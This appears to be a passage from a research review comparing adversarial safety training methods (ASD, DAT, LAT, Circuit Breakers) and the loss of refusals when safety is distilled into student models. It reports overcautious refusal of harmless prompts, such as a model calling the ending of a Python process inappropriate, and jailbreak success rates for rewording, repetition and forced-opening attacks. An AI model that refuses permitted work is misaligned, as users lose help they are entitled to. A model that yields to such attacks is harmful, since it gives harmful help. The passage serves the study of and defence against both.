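Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested ASD on 100 harmful requests that weren't in its training data. The attack columns give the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one attempt. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Model | Any attack | Rewording by another model | Unaltered request, 1,000 tries | MMLU | Harmless prompts answered |
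|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 92 | 29 | 78.9 | 84.0 |
| With DAT | 44 | 35 | 1 | 77.3 | 50.0 |
| With ASD, round 5 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 78.2 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 | 70 | 37 | 63.8 | 80.0 |
| With DAT | 47 | 38 | 0 | 63.1 | 42.4 |
| With LAT | 96 | 56 | 4 | 61.9 | 52.8 |
| With Circuit Breakers | 98 | 48 | 14 | 63.6 | 79.2 |
| With ASD, round 7 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 63.3 | 44.0 |

ASD had the lowest overall attack success on both models, but each result comes from one training run. The Llama figure is also slightly too low, because the researchers chose round 7 for its low attack success on these same test requests. Attack success was 14% in round 9 and 16% in round 10.

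Much of the advantage over DAT comes from the researchers' version of an attack in which another model rewords the request. It succeeded on 35% of requests against the DAT-trained Qwen, while DAT's paper reported 0%. The researchers' version may be a better test, since it is also much stronger against the original Qwen (92% versus 45%).

The table provides little evidence about new kinds of attack, because most of the attacks were also used in training. One exception is repeating the unaltered request, which was not used to train Qwen. ASD and DAT both reduced that attack's success rate on Qwen to 1%. In a separate one-round experiment that left the same attack out of Llama's training, its success rate rose from 37% to 53%. The main Llama model's training data included the unaltered request.

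Neither model was trained on forced openings. On Qwen, ASD refused outright more often than DAT at every opening length tested. On Llama, after eight forced tokens, DAT refused outright 16% of the time and ASD only 6%. Both still gave harmful answers about 9% of the time, because responses that weren't outright refusals often changed the subject or became incoherent. The evidence that ASD teaches a model to recover from a forced opening is therefore limited to Qwen.

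MMLU scores hardly changed, but the models refused harmless questions much more often. ASD raised Qwen's refusal rate on harmless prompts with a double meaning, such as "killing" a computer process, from 8% to 68%, while DAT raised it to 20%. Some of these refusals were partial. In one case, the model called ending a Python process inappropriate and then explained how to do it.

Lower attack success is less of an improvement if the model also refuses more harmless requests, so it helps to compare earlier rounds. After three rounds, at least one attack succeeded against Llama on 34% of requests, and Llama answered 60% of the harmless prompts. Both results were better than DAT's. Half of Llama's anchor prompts were harmless requests resembling harmful ones, which may partly explain these results. Qwen's anchor used only ordinary prompts, and after three rounds Qwen answered just 25.6% of XSTest.

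### What the ablations leave open

The anchor is essential because one round without it taught Llama to refuse almost everything. The model answered none of the harmless prompts, and attacks succeeded 1% of the time. After one round with the anchor, it answered 75.6% of the harmless prompts, and attacks succeeded 98% of the time.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also trained Llama on refusals written by the teacher, using the same attacks. After one round with an anchor, attacks succeeded on 51% of requests, and the model answered 40.4% of harmless prompts. After three rounds, attacks succeeded on only 2% of requests, but the model answered only 3.6% of harmless prompts. ASD's main Llama run balanced these two rates better, but it used a different anchor and gave the teacher an extra instruction. The researchers note that they still need matched comparisons with forward KL and with fixed replies.

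The experiment also can't separate the benefit of searching for hard prompts from that of the teacher's feedback, because it had no control with a fixed set of attacks or with rewordings the model already refused. On Qwen, the number of successful rewordings kept for training did fall from 5,784 in the first round to 11 in the fifth, which shows that the model learned to resist those attacks on the training requests.

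### Loss of refusals in distilled students

Most distilled students learn general skills, not refusals. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small chatbots on about 15,000 harmless instructions, with teachers of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the same model families. They tried this with and without the special markers that normally separate the user's message from the reply. These are the percentages of harmful requests in HarmBench that each student answered:

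| Student | Before | Distilled without markers | Distilled with markers | Fine-tuned with markers, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

The students refused less often after training, even though the training data was harmless. Fine-tuning without a teacher also reduced refusals, so distillation isn't the only cause. Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the student's use of the markers. But when only the Llama student used them, its score was 13.4%, close to where it started. The large increases came when teacher and student used the same format, possibly because mismatched formats made the student learn less from the teacher.

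Students trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers don't inherit the external risk-control system that provides part of its protection. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports unsafe replies on more than 20% of its test prompts without that system and around 10% with it. In Chinese tests, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that six R1 students were about two points worse than their base models at identifying risky content, though they gave fewer harmful replies.

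A better teacher doesn't guarantee a safer student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students trained to reason about safety before answering were less safe than their teachers, and that the gap didn't depend only on the teacher's ability. The paper traces some unsafe replies to behavior retained from the student's original training. Distillation can also make a student refuse too often. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), a student distilled from a reasoning model refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while an ordinary instruction-trained model refused 0.5%.

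### Adding adversarial prompts to the data

Training on a safe teacher's replies to harmful prompts seems an obvious remedy, but it can make matters worse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained three students on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 such prompts in ten languages. On a different set of harmful prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe replies only 3.1% of the time. The students' rates were:

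| Student | Before | All o1-mini replies | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's could be due to chance. About a third of o1-mini's replies were "boundary" cases that discussed a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help. A small student may learn from these to discuss such subjects without learning where to stop. Training only on simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than their original versions, but Gemma was still less safe than its original version.

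This is consistent with the case against fixed refusals. Simple refusals teach the student a safe opening, which is often enough when the attacker can't choose how the reply begins. Zhang and colleagues didn't test forced openings. They also didn't select prompts that each student had failed on, or compare the simple refusals with an equally large random sample of replies. Their result therefore shows that the teacher's replies matter, but it doesn't show that hard prompts do. All three students lost 4 to 9 points on school maths problems, whichever replies they trained on.

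Other safety training has restored direct refusals in R1 students. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter student passed every test with an openly harmful request but were less reliable when they had to infer the harmful purpose from several pieces of text. *ThinkSafe* (2026) found that safety data from another model sometimes helped, raising one R1 student's safety score by 25.3%, but consistently reduced reasoning performance. Data the student generated itself largely avoided this reduction, which is a practical reason to use self-distillation.

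Restored refusals also need to last through later training. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation from a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher that had seen safety data throughout its original training. After later fine-tuning on maths, attack success against a student of the same size rose by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 points for one given only ordinary safety training. The student also scored 48.2% on general tests, compared with its teacher's 27.4%, so it could learn the teacher's refusals without becoming as weak at other tasks.
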